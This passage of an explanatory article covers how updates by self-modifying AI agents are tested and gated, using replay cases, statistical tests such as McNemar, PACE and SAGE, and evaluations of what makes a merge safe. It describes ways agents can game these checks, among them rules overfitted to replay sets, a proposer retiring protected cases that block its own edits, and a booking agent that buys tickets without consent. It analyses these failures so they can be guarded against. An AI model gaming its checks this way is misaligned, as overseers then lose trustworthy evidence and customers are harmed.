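1. An evaluator scores each turn from 0 to 1. It raises an alert if a score stalls, meaning that ten turns bring no meaningful gain and the best score is still below 0.5, or if a score falls more than 0.15 below its best.
2. If a more detailed check confirms an error, the harness stores the session as a replay case and posts a notice.
3. The agent reads the notice, inspects the failed turn and writes a candidate rule.
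4. The gate replays up to three failure cases that match the alert and up to two protected cases, with the candidate rule in force.

The gate promotes the rule if the target score rises by at least 0.05 on at least one failure case and no score falls by 0.05 or more on any replayed case.

The harness stores a session only after a confirmed error, and it protects whatever the agent still did right in that session, such as correct tool calls in a task it never finished. It would not store a session in which the booking agent answered a price question correctly and made no errors. This gate could therefore miss the booking rule's worst fault, unless a session with some other error happened to include a similar question.

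### Rules that fixed one case and broke another

Tayebati and colleagues ran 16 matched pairs of agents, each with one agent using the harness and one without it, across four models and four sets of tasks. The tasks covered everyday apps (the AppWorld benchmark), the command line (Terminal-Bench), and airline and retail customer service (τ²-Bench). The agents proposed 2,306 rules, of which the gate promoted 1,244 and rejected 1,062.

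Replay decided 803 of these verdicts, promoting 420 rules and rejecting 383. Of the 383 rejected rules, 211 (55%) improved performance on the failure that prompted them but made a protected case worse. A gate that tested only the original failure would have merged all 211. The other 172 brought no improvement.

The true number of harmful rules could be higher or lower than 211. It could be higher because the gate checked at most two protected cases per round and did not choose them for their relevance to the rule. It could be lower because the gate compared a single new run with the scores from the original session, without running the old rules again. Behaviour qualifies as protected because it scored well once, and a lucky high score tends to fall on a second attempt regardless of the rule. Five sessions with four scores each also give a rule 20 chances to fail. If a harmless rule had an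 independent 5% chance of failing each one, the gate would reject it 64% of the time. Some drops, including one of 0.60 in task completion, were much too large for chance to be the likely explanation. But Tayebati and colleagues did not repeat any replays to see how often the verdict would change.

The average task score was higher with the harness in all 16 pairs, but only two of the differences were statistically distinguishable from zero. The largest clear gain was on retail customer service with Claude Sonnet 5, where the score rose from 0.669 to 0.701. The harness raised spending to 1.72 times the original level, including the cost of writing rules. Runs took 1.7 to 7 times as long, mainly because the agent waited for the evaluator after each turn.

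Even a clear gain would not show that the gate helped, since the agents without the harness wrote no rules. Showing that would require a comparison with an agent that writes rules in the same way but merges them immediately. Tayebati and colleagues designed this experiment but did not run it. They point out that such an agent would not simply end up with the 211 rejected rules, because each bad rule it kept would lead to different failures and therefore different proposals. Many of the rejected rules might also have done little harm.

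### Forward trials

When the gate can't replay a case, or replay is still inconclusive after three attempts, the harness runs a forward trial, leaving the rule in live use and counting how often the same failure appears in the next three sessions. The gate promotes the rule if the failure disappears or becomes at least 5 percentage points less frequent. If there is no earlier record, the gate treats the failure as having occurred in every earlier session, so one session without it out of three is enough to promote the rule.

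Forward trials include no protected cases, so they can't detect harm to other behaviour. The new sessions also involve different tasks from the one that failed, so a rule can seem to fix the failure when the new task was just easy. On Terminal-Bench, where each replay would have meant rebuilding the whole environment, forward trials promoted all 70 proposed rules.

The booking rule could easily pass such a trial. Three customers in a row might order a flight by name and get it sooner, and the gate would merge the rule before anyone asked about a price. If one of the three did ask, a real customer would get a ticket they didn't want. A forward trial therefore suits changes whose errors the agency can quickly notice and fix.

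Tayebati and colleagues state that forward trials decided every case that replay did not. By that account, 824 of the 1,244 promoted rules were accepted through forward trials, the weaker test. This is hard to reconcile with their separate count of validation events, in which replay makes up between 58% and 92% of the activity in every run outside Terminal-Bench.

Rules that pass individually can still do harm together. In the AppWorld run with GPT-5.6-Luna, the average number of active rules rose from 13 in the first quarter of the tasks to 70 in the last, while the harness's advantage in average score fell from +0.017 to −0.016. Either the growing rule set diluted the model's attention or some rules gave conflicting advice, and the data don't show which. The harness's guard retests all active rules together, but it checks for a fall of 0.05 on a single stored case, and this decline was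 smaller and spread over many tasks. With GPT-5.6-Terra on the same tasks, the agent kept its advantage even though the rule set grew from 10 to 47.

### Overfitting to the replay set

If a gate uses the same replay tasks for every proposal, the agent may learn to pass only those tasks. For example, the booking agent could write a rule to quote the price when someone asks about the 9:40 to Lisbon with a suitcase. It would pass that task but still book an unwanted ticket for the next customer who asks about Porto.

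In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the gain from improving a harness carries over to new tasks. They divided the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 for improving the harness, 10 for choosing the best version and 34 for the final test. Averaged over three models, the improved harness solved 63.2% of the final tasks, the same as the original. When they used all 89 tasks for both improving and scoring the harness, the average rose from 67.6% to 69.7%.

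The researchers offer other explanations besides overfitting. One is that a model with a basic prompt and a command line can already solve most of the solvable tasks in this benchmark, so a better harness can add little. On a set of unfamiliar video games, where there was more room for improvement, changes to the harness raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 43.3 to 77.5. But the agent adapted its harness to each game separately, so the result doesn't show that such changes transfer to other tasks.

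Wang, Ge and colleagues did find gains that transferred when they tested their harnesses on 107 newer tasks, most in programming languages that the optimiser had never practised on. The starting harness solved 27.4% of the tasks, and four existing methods ended within two points of that. With VERSE's tools and an optimiser that could revise its own procedures, all four beat the starting harness by between 2.8 and 10.3 points. The risk of overfitting therefore depends on the method, and an agency can take steps to limit it.

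Hiding the content of the test tasks keeps the proposer from copying it, but each verdict still reveals something about the tasks. A proposer that learns which cases its last edit broke can keep adjusting the edit until they pass. Wang, Ge and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting bias that depends on how much the feedback reveals about the validation set. An agency can reveal less by reporting only whether the candidate passed, though the proposer then has less to learn from.

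*HarnessEvolve* (2026) uses a separate judge to read the proposed files and reject any that contain a failed request together with its correct answer. This would stop the rule about the 9:40 with a suitcase, but not a general-sounding rule that happens to fit only the replay set. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) makes that kind of rule less likely to succeed by drawing each batch of training tasks from five benchmarks in different domains, so an edit has to work for all of them.

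Even with these measures, an updated agent still needs a final check on fresh tasks. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing it with a frozen copy of the old agent, under the same conditions, on tasks that had no role in building or choosing the update. The booking agency gets new conversations every week, so it can set some aside, use them for a check every few months, and then move them into the ordinary replay set.

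Good replay results may still be a poor predictor of how a change performs on new tasks. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces EvoPathBench, a benchmark of trading tasks that tracks agents as they update their memories and skills. The paper compares an updater that saved changes freely with a stricter one that saved a change only if it brought an improvement and no regression on validation tasks. It then tests every proposed change on unseen tasks. The stricter updater saved a harmful change in 6.2% of decisions, compared with 12.4% for the freer one. But it also passed over a better candidate in 16.5% of decisions, which the freer one never did. For both updaters, validation results agreed with results on the unseen tasks only about 56% of the time. The stricter updater was safer mainly because it accepted fewer changes, and it was no better at recognising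 good ones.

### When a protected case is out of date

A protected case treats the incumbent's behaviour as right, which may stop being true. Suppose the agency starts to offer free cancellation within 24 hours and decides that customers who clearly order a flight no longer need to confirm. A change that adds this rule will fail any protected case that requires the confirmation question. As such cases accumulate, it becomes harder for the agent to change at all.

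EvoPathBench measures retention and revision separately. Each stream of tasks gives the agent five chances to update its artifacts. In an Interference stream, the agent learns from two episodes of one kind of trading task and then from three unrelated episodes, and a hidden test shows whether it has lost the original skill. In a Reversal stream, a market relation holds for three episodes and then changes. The agent takes a hidden test under the new relation before it sees any evidence of the change, and again after one and two episodes of it. The results show whether the agent has replaced its old rule.

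Forgetting was uncommon but sometimes severe. The SkillOpt method lost performance in 20.8% of cases, slightly less often than an agent that never updated, whose results still varied from run to run. When performance fell, the average loss was 5.6 points for SkillOpt and 3.1 for the agent that never updated. An average over all tasks can hide such losses, which is a good reason to keep protected cases despite their drawbacks.

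Lin and colleagues found no method that reliably adapted to rule changes. A memory that drew a rule from each single episode had the largest average gain after two episodes of new evidence, but it did worse than no learning on ordinary unseen tasks. SkillBoost, the best method on ordinary unseen tasks, gained 0.67 points after one episode under the new relation, and the gain shrank to 0.28 after the second. None of the revision effects remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

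The stricter updater adapted slightly better than the open one, with a revision gain 0.42 points higher after one episode and 0.12 points higher after two. It also forgot less. These differences are too uncertain to show that a gate helps agents adapt, but they don't support the worry that protecting against regressions makes agents too rigid to adapt. Each stream contained only five updates, so the result may not hold for a gate whose protected cases have built up over years.

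The agency can avoid much of the problem by testing outcomes instead of steps. A case that requires the confirmation question would reject every version of the booking rule, including the narrow one that skips the question only for a clear order at a fare the customer has seen. A case that requires the right ticket at a price the customer has accepted would pass that version and still catch the unwanted bookings. Chawla and Koul's tests similarly checked whether the tool had blocked the unsafe action, not how it worded the result, and they passed all 30 harmless rewordings that the researchers tried.

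Sometimes a case's expected outcome has to change. If the agency decides to hold a seat for anyone who asks about a price, a case that forbids any reservation without an order becomes wrong. The agency must then retire or rewrite the case, which is safe only if each case includes a note of the policy behind it. A person who knows the policy should make that decision, because a proposer that can retire protected cases can remove any that block its own edit.

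## Comparing the old and new versions

The agency runs the old and new versions on the replay tasks it has chosen. If the old version handles 60 of 100 requests correctly and the new one handles 66, that difference is weak grounds for merging the new version, because the old one might score higher if the agency ran the same test again.

### Why one agent gets two different scores

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually picking each token at random from the likely options. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Given the same request twice, the booking agent may ask about the fare first one time and go straight to the search tool the other. A simulated customer, usually also a language model, adds more variation.

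Small differences can grow over a long task, so two runs that differ by a single overlong reply can end very differently. In *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) studied a household agent whose replies often hit a length limit before it had chosen an action, which wasted the step. The cut-off reply then appeared in the history that the agent read next, which made another overlong reply more likely. The agent wasted 27% of steps that followed a useful step, but 80% of those that followed six or more wasted steps in a row.

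*Self-Evolving Agent Harnesses via Gated Semantic Quality-Diversity* (2026) reports that the score from a single evaluation swings by about 5 points on borderline tasks. On the AppWorld benchmark, an unchanged agent's score changed by about 9 points when the researchers ran it again, so an edit that does nothing can easily appear to gain that much.

### Pairs instead of averages

Two versions can score differently because one is better, because of chance, or because one got easier requests. Running both versions on the same 100 requests removes the last cause. It also lets the agency compare the two versions' results on each request, which is called a paired comparison. The scores of 60 and 66 might break down like this.

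| | Candidate right | Candidate wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent right | 59 | 1 |
| Incumbent wrong | 7 | 33 |

The versions agree on 92 requests, which give no information about which one is better. The other eight are discordant pairs, meaning that exactly one version solves each of them. The candidate wins seven and loses one. If the edit made no difference, each discordant pair would be equally likely to favor either version, and the candidate would win seven or more of the eight with a probability of 9/256, or about 3.5%. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar published in 1947.

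The 6-point difference is much less convincing when only the two averages are compared. The standard error, the typical size of a chance deviation, is then 6.8 points, compared with 2.8 points when it is computed from the pairs. Both calculations use the same runs and scores, but the paired one leaves out the variation between easy and hard requests.

Pairing helps less when an agent's result on the same task often changes, since these random changes also produce discordant pairs. One remedy is to run each version several times per task. Luo, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessBank*, a later version of the quality-diversity paper, use three attempts. For each task, they subtract the incumbent's average score from the candidate's. They then compute

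z = d / (s / √n),

where d is the average of these differences, s is their standard deviation and n is the number of tasks. The gate requires z to be at least 1.96, which a useless change would reach about 2.5% of the time. This formula also works for tasks with partial credit, which McNemar's test can't handle.

Another way to reduce the noise is to give both versions the same random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, two runs with the same seed were identical until the edit led to a different reply.

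### Offline pairs and live splits

A paired comparison has to run in the sandbox because a real customer can't make the same booking twice with two different agents. With real customers, the agency can use a live split, often called an A/B test, which randomly assigns each new customer to one of the two versions.

A live split is a forward trial with a control group, which the Self-Healing Harness's forward trials lacked. The old and new versions run during the same weeks, so a fare sale or a model update affects both groups.

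Without pairs, however, differences between customers add noise again. Suppose an edit raises the share of correct bookings from 60% to 65%. The agency would need nearly 1,500 customers for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting this improvement with a standard two-sided test at the 5% level. Half of these customers would also face the candidate's mistakes, so a live split makes most sense after the candidate has passed an offline comparison.

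### Keeping whatever scored higher

Many self-modifying agents compare versions without statistical tests. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) describes the usual rule, called greedy acceptance, which is to keep a change if the score on a small test set went up.

Suppose a candidate has no true effect and the test produces eight discordant pairs. The score goes up if the candidate wins at least five of them. Of the 256 equally likely sequences of wins and losses, 56 contain five wins, 28 contain six, 8 contain seven and 1 contains eight. The useless change therefore passes with probability 93/256, or about 36%. If the proposer writes 20 such candidates, the gate will merge about seven of them on average. The chance that it merges none is about 1 in 8,000.

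Harmful edits can also pass the comparison. A candidate that wins only 40% of its discordant pairs still has about a 17% chance of winning at least five out of eight.

ZayxShawn compares this to p-hacking, in which a researcher tests many hypotheses on one dataset and reports the ones that look significant. A larger test set makes each comparison less noisy, but the noise falls only in proportion to the square root of the test set's size, and an agent that runs for months can keep adding comparisons.

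Picking the version with the highest score also makes it look better than it is. Luo and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine on coding tasks and selected the best of 15 generations. It had solved 11 of 15 tasks in a single run but solved only 8 when they tested it again. On a set of maths problems, the version they selected this way scored 1.1 points lower than the original agent on new tasks.

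They also ran their own system on Terminal-Bench without the significance test. Two changes whose gains were indistinguishable from noise entered the pool of successful versions, and the system ran to its limit of 20 rounds, whereas with the test it stopped after 10. Greedy rules still recorded progress in 62% to 76% of rounds once there was nothing left to gain. The final agent scored the same with or without the test, so in this case the false gains mainly wasted computing time.

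### Turning the comparison into a bet

ZayxShawn's alternative, PACE (Paired Anytime-valid Commit Evaluation), treats the comparison as a series of bets on the candidate. The gate starts each trial with a wealth of 1.

1. It runs the incumbent and the candidate on the same task.
2. If both succeed or both fail, it leaves the wealth unchanged.
3. If only the candidate succeeds, it multiplies the wealth by 1.5. If only the incumbent succeeds, it multiplies the wealth by 0.5.
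4. It merges the change as soon as the wealth reaches 20. If the tasks run out first, it rejects the change.

This amounts to betting half the current wealth on every discordant pair. The gate can bet any fixed fraction λ, where 0 ≤ λ < 1, so that a win multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ and a loss multiplies it by 1 − λ. It merges the change when the wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the highest acceptable chance of a false merge. PACE uses λ = 0.5 and α = 0.05.

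A threshold of 20 limits the error to 5% because the expected wealth never rises above 1 when the candidate is no better than the incumbent. Such a candidate wins each discordant pair with a probability of at most one half. At exactly one half, multiplying the wealth by 1.5 after a win and by 0.5 after a loss leaves the expected wealth unchanged, however many pairs the gate runs.

A gambler might play this game and leave as soon as the wealth reaches 20. Choosing when to leave can't make a fair game profitable, so the gambler's average final wealth is still at most 1. If more than one game in 20 reached a wealth of 20, those games alone would push the average above 1. The chance of ever reaching 20 is therefore at most 1/20, or 5%, a result called Ville's inequality. This guarantee is "anytime-valid", meaning that it covers every moment of the game, so the gate can check the wealth after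 each pair and stop early without weakening it.

Repeating an ordinary significance test after every result makes a useless candidate more likely to pass. The exact McNemar test at the 5% level accepts a candidate that wins five discordant pairs out of five, which a useless candidate has a 1/32 chance of doing. If a gate repeated that test after every discordant pair and merged at the first success, a useless candidate would have a nearly 10% chance of passing within 20 pairs. With PACE, the chance is about 2%.

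The price is that PACE needs more wins.

| Losses so far | Wins needed to merge | Wealth at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 25.6 |
| 1 | 10 | 28.8 |
| 2 | 11 | 21.6 |
| 3 | 13 | 24.3 |
| 5 | 16 | 20.5 |

A candidate with seven wins and no losses has a wealth of only 17.1, so it needs an eighth win to pass. The candidate with seven wins and one loss, which passed McNemar's test, ends with a wealth of 8.5 under PACE and does not pass.

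In the four-request trial of the booking rule, both versions booked the first customer's seat correctly, so the request that inspired the rule counts as a tie. The price question and the changed fare count as losses, which reduce the wealth to 0.25. The rule earns no credit for saving the customer a message, because PACE compares only whether the results are correct. ZayxShawn notes that the method also works with pairwise preferences, so the agency could count a shorter conversation as a win, provided both versions reach the right booking.

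### How PACE performed

ZayxShawn tested PACE on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The main tests used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. In each round, a separate language model proposed one edit to the agent's prompt. The gate used the results on 40 development problems, and a further 120 audit problems showed whether each merged change had actually raised accuracy.

In the controlled setting, the prompt started with one deliberately harmful instruction, so removing it was a very large improvement. In the noisy setting, there was no large improvement to find, and the agent ran at a temperature of 0.7. The controlled results are averages over five seeds, and the noisy results are averages over three.

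| Setting and model | Rule | Merges per run | False merges, by audit | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled, 1.5B | Greedy | 3.4 | 42% | +57 points |
| | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | +57 points |
| Controlled, 3B | Greedy | 3.0 | 30% | +54 points |
| | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | +74 points |
| Noisy, 0.5B | Greedy | 20.7 | 82% | −5 points |
| | PACE | 0.3 | 33% | 0 |
| Noisy, 1.5B | Greedy | 15.3 | 72% | −3 points |
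| | PACE | 0.3 | 33% | −1 point |
| Noisy, 3B | Greedy | 13.3 | 100% | 0 |
| | PACE | 0 | None merged | 0 |

PACE found the one real improvement and merged almost nothing else, though the two 33% figures rest on about one merge in three runs. PACE also saved about 18% of the evaluations by stopping early in clear cases. Greedy acceptance clearly harmed only the smallest model. At 1.5B, the average loss of 3 points was smaller than the variation between seeds, and the 3B model lost nothing even though all its merges were false. The 20-point difference between the rules in the controlled 3B runs is also uncertain, because the results of greedy acceptance varied widely between seeds.

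The controlled setting was an easy test because an edit that raises accuracy by 57 points produces eight wins in about 14 problems. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of problems did just as well, so these runs support paired testing in general more than PACE's stopping rule. When ZayxShawn planted a milder instruction whose removal was worth 18 points, PACE gained only 14 on average. Greedy acceptance gained all 18, but 17% of its merges were harmful. PACE's smaller gain fits the arithmetic, since an 18-point gain on 40 problems means about seven more wins than losses, and PACE needs at least eight.

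ZayxShawn repeated the tests on a second arithmetic benchmark and on multiple-choice science questions, with similar results. However, all the agents were small models from one family, and all the changes were prompt edits. ZayxShawn argues that the method would in principle also work for changes to skills, tools or code, because it needs only pairs of results, but doesn't test this.

### One candidate or a whole run

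The 5% bound applies to each candidate separately. If an agent tries 20 useless candidates, PACE allows up to one false merge on average. If the trials were independent and each reached the full 5%, the chance of at least one false merge would be 64%.

The bound also assumes that a useless candidate has at most an even chance of winning each new discordant pair. This assumption can fail if the proposer has overfitted to the replay set, since its rule could then win eight pairs in a row without helping any new customer. ZayxShawn acknowledges that the proof doesn't cover how earlier results shape later proposals.

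Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, aims to limit the chance of any false merge over an entire run. The method sets a total error budget, such as 5%, and gives each successive test a smaller share. The share for test number k is

δₖ = δ₀ / (Z · k · log²(k + 1)),

where δ₀ is the total budget, log is the natural logarithm and Z is about 3.39. With this value of Z, the shares add up to exactly δ₀ even if the agent goes on testing forever, so nobody has to decide in advance how many changes it may try. Sengupta points out that a similar formula with 2 in place of Z would overspend the budget by 69%.

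Sengupta's gate doesn't use PACE's bets, but combining the two shows how quickly the requirement rises.

| Test | Share of a 5% budget | Wins needed with no losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3.1% | 9 |
| 2nd | 0.61% | 13 |
| 3rd | 0.26% | 15 |
| 10th | 0.026% | 21 |
| 20th | 0.008% | 24 |

Under a stricter error budget, a good edit needs three times as many wins by the twentieth test as it does under PACE. ZayxShawn tried a different correction across the whole run, controlling the proportion of false merges. At its strictest setting, it missed the planted improvement. PACE's error rate may be reasonable when a bad merge is easy to undo, but a change that is hard to reverse justifies the stricter budget.

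### When an edit changes what the agent will face

Replay tasks come from conversations with the old version, but merging a change may alter later conversations. If the booking agent stops asking for confirmation, cautious customers may start to phrase every question defensively, or go elsewhere. Even a comparison that is accurate for last month's customers could therefore be wrong about how the new version will perform after the merge.

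Sengupta builds an allowance for this into the gate. It runs both versions on the same tasks with the same seeds and computes a confidence sequence for the average gain, which is a range that remains valid however often the gate looks at it. The gate takes the lower end of this range and subtracts a penalty:

adjusted gain = lower bound on the gain − ε · W₁.

W₁, the Wasserstein distance, measures how much the scores changed. For two equally long lists of scores, it is the average gap between scores in the same position once both lists are sorted. The factor ε is how strongly the agent's environment reacts to a change in the agent. If the booking agent's success rate rises from 60% to 66%, W₁ is 0.06, and with an ε of 0.5 the gate subtracts 3 percentage points.

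The correction addresses a real problem, but only indirectly. W₁ compares two sets of scores on the same old tasks, so it doesn't measure any change in the customers. It also treats a rise in scores the same as a fall, so a larger improvement receives a larger penalty. Whether the correction works depends on ε, which the agency would have to estimate from earlier changes, and Sengupta acknowledges that the correction needs a reliable limit on ε.

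The gate accepts a change if the adjusted gain is above a small negative tolerance, so by design it can accept a slightly worse change. Its 5% budget therefore doesn't limit false merges in quite the sense used for PACE.

Sengupta doesn't prove that the combined method keeps its guarantee when the agent writes its own changes. Sengupta also left this gate out of the paper's coding runs because it took too long, so there is no live evidence for it. The shrinking budget is useful, and an agency could adopt it without the correction for shift, which remains untested. For now, a live split gives the agency more direct evidence of how customers react.

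### How many tasks a small improvement needs

A strict gate also rejects good edits. A test's statistical power is its chance of detecting an improvement of a given size, and this chance can be very low for small improvements.

An edit that fixes 5% of requests and breaks none wins an average of one discordant pair per 20 requests. It therefore needs about 160 requests, or 320 runs across both versions, to collect the eight wins that PACE requires. A set of exactly 160 requests has only about a 55% chance of producing eight wins, and a 90% chance requires about 235 requests. On the 40 problems in ZayxShawn's experiments, the edit would win two pairs on average, and PACE would almost always reject it.

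These figures assume that both versions always get the same result on requests the change doesn't affect. If random variation makes the candidate win on another 5% of requests and lose on 5%, it wins two-thirds of its discordant pairs, and PACE typically needs about 500 requests.

With more noise, extra requests stop helping. Because PACE bets half its wealth each time, the wealth tends to grow only if the candidate wins more than about 63% of its discordant pairs. A candidate that wins 60% is better than the old version, but the wealth gained from its wins doesn't make up for the wealth lost from its losses. Betting one-fifth of the wealth instead would usually let this candidate pass eventually. The 5% bound would still hold, but a candidate with no losses would need 17 wins instead of 8.

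Luo and colleagues' results show the same difficulty with a different test. On SWE-bench, a set of software repairs, their improved harness gained 5.1 points on 26 test tasks, with a z of only 0.78. With the same gain and variation, they would need about 164 tasks to reach 1.96. On Terminal-Bench, the harness they selected gained 6.3 points on 53 training tasks, and *Self-Evolving Agent Harnesses via Gated Semantic Quality-Diversity* gives the z as 1.60. That harness then gained a statistically significant 9.3 points on new tasks. A gate that required a z of 1.96 on the full set of training tasks would have discarded it.

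An agent with few replay tasks therefore can't both keep false merges rare and catch small improvements. It can test less often and save its tasks for the most promising edits. Sengupta's gate does something similar. It first tries each candidate on one task that the agent is known to be able to solve, and rejects the candidate if it shows no promise.

### Four nights of self-testing

Fan and colleagues applied paired tests to an agent that edited its own model weights. A change to weights is harder to read than a change to a file, but the procedure would work for either. The agent, built on Qwen3.5-27B, did household tasks in a text simulation during the "day". At "night", it examined its records, looked for the cause of its failures and wrote edits.

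Each test ran the edited and unedited agents on the same practice tasks with the same seeds. The agent was instructed to treat any difference within two standard errors as noise. Once per night, it could request a confirmation test of an edit it planned to keep, using 256 tasks that were unavailable for its other tests. It was instructed to keep the edit only if the failure it targeted became clearly less common and the number of completed tasks didn't clearly fall.

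Over four nights, the agent kept one edit.

| Night | What the tests showed | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No edit improved the number of completed tasks | Withdrawn without a confirmation |
| 2 | Five of 13 tests clearly positive, none clearly negative; wasted steps fell by 6.3 points in the confirmation | Kept |
| 3 | None of 14 tests clearly positive, two clearly negative | Withdrawn without a confirmation |
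| 4 | Completed tasks seemed to rise, always within the noise; no improvement in the confirmation | Withdrawn |

The confirmation matters because the agent ran so many tests. If 13 independent tests each have about a 2% chance of a false success, the chance of at least one is about 26%. A single test on reserved tasks brings the chance of a false success back to about 2%. Reusing the reserved tasks weakens this protection. The researchers reserved 300 tasks in all, so the confirmations on the second and fourth nights must have shared at least 212 tasks.

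The agent mainly measured wasted steps, which vary much less from run to run than completed tasks do, so it had enough statistical power to recognise a useful edit in one night. On tasks it had not used on any night, the edit reduced wasted steps by 6.4 points, nearly the same as in the confirmation. It also raised the share of completed tasks from 41.6% to 45.2%, but the researchers needed 48 seeds per task and thousands of runs to establish this increase.

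The confirmation could not have shown the 3.6-point gain. In the large test, 15.5% of paired runs changed from failure to success and 11.9% changed from success to failure. At those rates, a comparison on 256 tasks has a standard error of about 3.3 points, almost as large as the gain. A real loss of several points could also have passed as "not clearly fallen". PACE would usually have rejected this edit too, because the edited version succeeded in only 57% of the pairs where the two versions' results differed. Even with the best-suited bet, about 13% of the wealth, PACE would need around 1,260 tasks to accept the edit.

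A more precise measure is useful only if it tracks what the agency cares about, as wasted steps did here but the number of messages per booking would not.

The study covers one simulated environment and one successful edit. Smaller models did worse under the same procedure. A 9B model never requested a test before its turns ran out, and its edit then failed the confirmation. A 4B model ran 15 tests, 14 of which were clearly negative, and withdrew. The overnight run that produced the successful edit took 7.7 hours on a single graphics processor, including 2.3 hours for the confirmation.

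### Crashes, timeouts and edits that never ran

A statistical test can mislead if the results it uses are wrong. If the sandbox crashes or the program that checks the answer runs out of time, the system may record a failure that the agent didn't cause. If someone repairs an unstable sandbox after the old version's runs but before the new version's, a useless edit can look like a major improvement. Alternating the two versions, instead of running all of one first, can reduce this risk.

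Crashes can make a comparison misleading even when they affect both versions equally. *Self-Evolving Agent Harnesses via Gated Semantic Quality-Diversity* gives an invented example with two tasks. Version X solves the first task 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time, an average of 50%. Version Y solves each task 40% of the time. The sandbox crashes in 80% of runs on the first task and never on the second.

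| | True success rate | Rate if crashes count as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Version X | 50% | 14% |
| Version Y | 40% | 24% |

The worse version now appears better because the crashes removed most of the evidence from the task on which X excels. Pairing doesn't solve this, and more runs would only make the wrong answer look more certain.

To prevent false gains, the paper's system checks the sandbox before each evaluation and repeats any run that fails for technical reasons, up to two more times. If the run still fails, the system scores it as zero and keeps the task in the total. Dropping such tasks would inflate the scores, because they tend to be the hard ones. The paper doesn't report how many false gains this prevented.

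In a paired comparison, the agency should use the same rule for both versions when deciding whether to repeat a run, and should base the decision on the error log without looking at which version failed. Repeating only the candidate's failures would give the candidate extra chances. A candidate that checks fares with five airlines may cause a timeout itself, and the agency should count that delay against the edit.

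A change can also get credit without running. Of ten changes tested on Terminal-Bench, four would have been accepted under a rule that kept any change that raised the average. One of the four was a procedure for shortening the agent's context that never activated in any run, so its apparent gain was due to chance. The paper also estimates that a change with no effect would get credit in a single-run comparison about 60% of the time.

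Luo and colleagues therefore make each change write a marker to the log whenever it takes effect, and reject any change that leaves none. This is easy for code. For a sentence in the booking agent's instructions, the log can show that the system loaded the sentence, but not whether the model acted on it. The agency can get better evidence by checking whether the replay set contains any customers who named a flight, and whether the candidate skipped the confirmation question for them.

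## When a change is safe enough to merge

A candidate can win its paired comparison and still be unsafe to merge. Suppose some customers used to leave when the booking agent asked them to confirm, but now complete their orders because the new rule skips the question. A gate that counts completed orders will record a clear improvement, even though the agent now sometimes spends a customer's money without permission. The agency must define "safe" before it can write a merge criterion.

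### Four meanings of "safe"

The word can refer to at least four requirements. Replay scores measure the first fairly well and the others poorly.

| Requirement | How the booking agent could fail it | What a replay score can show |
|---|---|---|
| No loss of task reliability | It starts to get baggage fees wrong | Most such losses, for the kinds of request in the replay set |
| No breach of a fixed rule | It buys a ticket without the customer's consent | Breaches that occur during the replay, if the scorer looks for them |
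| No new permission or reach | A rewritten search tool can now read passport numbers | Almost nothing, unless a replayed request uses the new access |
| No drift from what people want | It hurries customers into the first flight it finds | Nothing, if the score rewards quick bookings |

A change can add access that goes unused during testing. The agency could replay 200 bookings without the search tool ever opening a passport record, and the score would stay the same. Comparing the two versions' permission lists would reveal the new access immediately.

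Drift is harder to detect, because the score itself may reward it, as a count of messages rewards every dropped question.

The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) states that "Capability Evidence Is Not Safety Evidence". When an agent successfully reuses a learned skill, this shows that the skill carries over to later tasks. It is only weak evidence of safety unless the evaluation also recorded something relevant to safety, such as whether the agent had the authority to act.

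### How many fixes make up for one broken case

Even task reliability involves a trade-off, since most edits fix some cases and break others. A gate based only on the average will accept an edit that fixes 11 cases and breaks 10. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gate that penalizes such trade-offs more heavily. It is designed for agents that edit a skill document while the model stays fixed.

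SAGE runs the incumbent and the candidate on the same validation tasks. It counts the tasks that only the candidate solves (wins, w) and the tasks that only the incumbent solves (losses, ℓ). It merges the edit if three conditions hold.

1. The weighted gain, w − λℓ, is above zero. The weight λ is at least 1 and sets how many wins it takes to make up for one loss.
2. The wins are too numerous to put down to chance, given that weight.
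3. The candidate breaks at most a fraction τ of the tasks that the incumbent solves.

The second condition needs a break-even point. Let q be the probability that a discordant pair is a win. On average, each discordant pair then adds q − λ(1 − q) to the weighted gain, which is positive only if q is greater than λ/(1 + λ). The break-even point is therefore one half for λ = 1 and two-thirds for λ = 2. SAGE computes the probability that an edit exactly at this point would do at least as well as the candidate did:

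p = Pr[Bin(w + ℓ, λ/(1 + λ)) ≥ w],

where Bin(m, q) is the number of wins in m independent trials that each succeed with probability q. The gate requires p to be below a chosen level α. With λ = 1, this is the one-sided exact form of McNemar's test.

With α set to 5%, a candidate with 10 wins and 1 loss passes the gate if λ = 1 but fails if λ = 2. When λ = 1, an edit at the break-even point wins half its pairs, and the probability that it would win at least 10 of 11 is 12/2,048, or about 0.006. When λ = 2, the break-even edit wins two-thirds of its pairs, and that probability rises to about 0.075. This is above α, so the gate rejects the candidate even though its weighted gain is still positive, at 8.

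| Losses | Wins needed with λ = 1 | Wins needed with λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8 |
| 1 | 7 | 12 |
| 2 | 9 | 15 |

The cap in the third condition can block an edit regardless of how many wins it has. If the incumbent solves 20 validation tasks, a single loss is 5% of them, which exceeds a cap of 3%, so the edit is rejected.

Any edit that SAGE accepts has more wins than losses, so the ordinary gate would have accepted it too. Although SAGE is stricter, it produced stronger agents in Wang, Xia and colleagues' experiments. They ran the same edit-writing method with both gates, on five benchmarks and four models (DeepSeek-V4-flash, GLM-5.2, MiniMax-M3 and Qwen3.6). The ranges below cover the four models, and the last column is their average.

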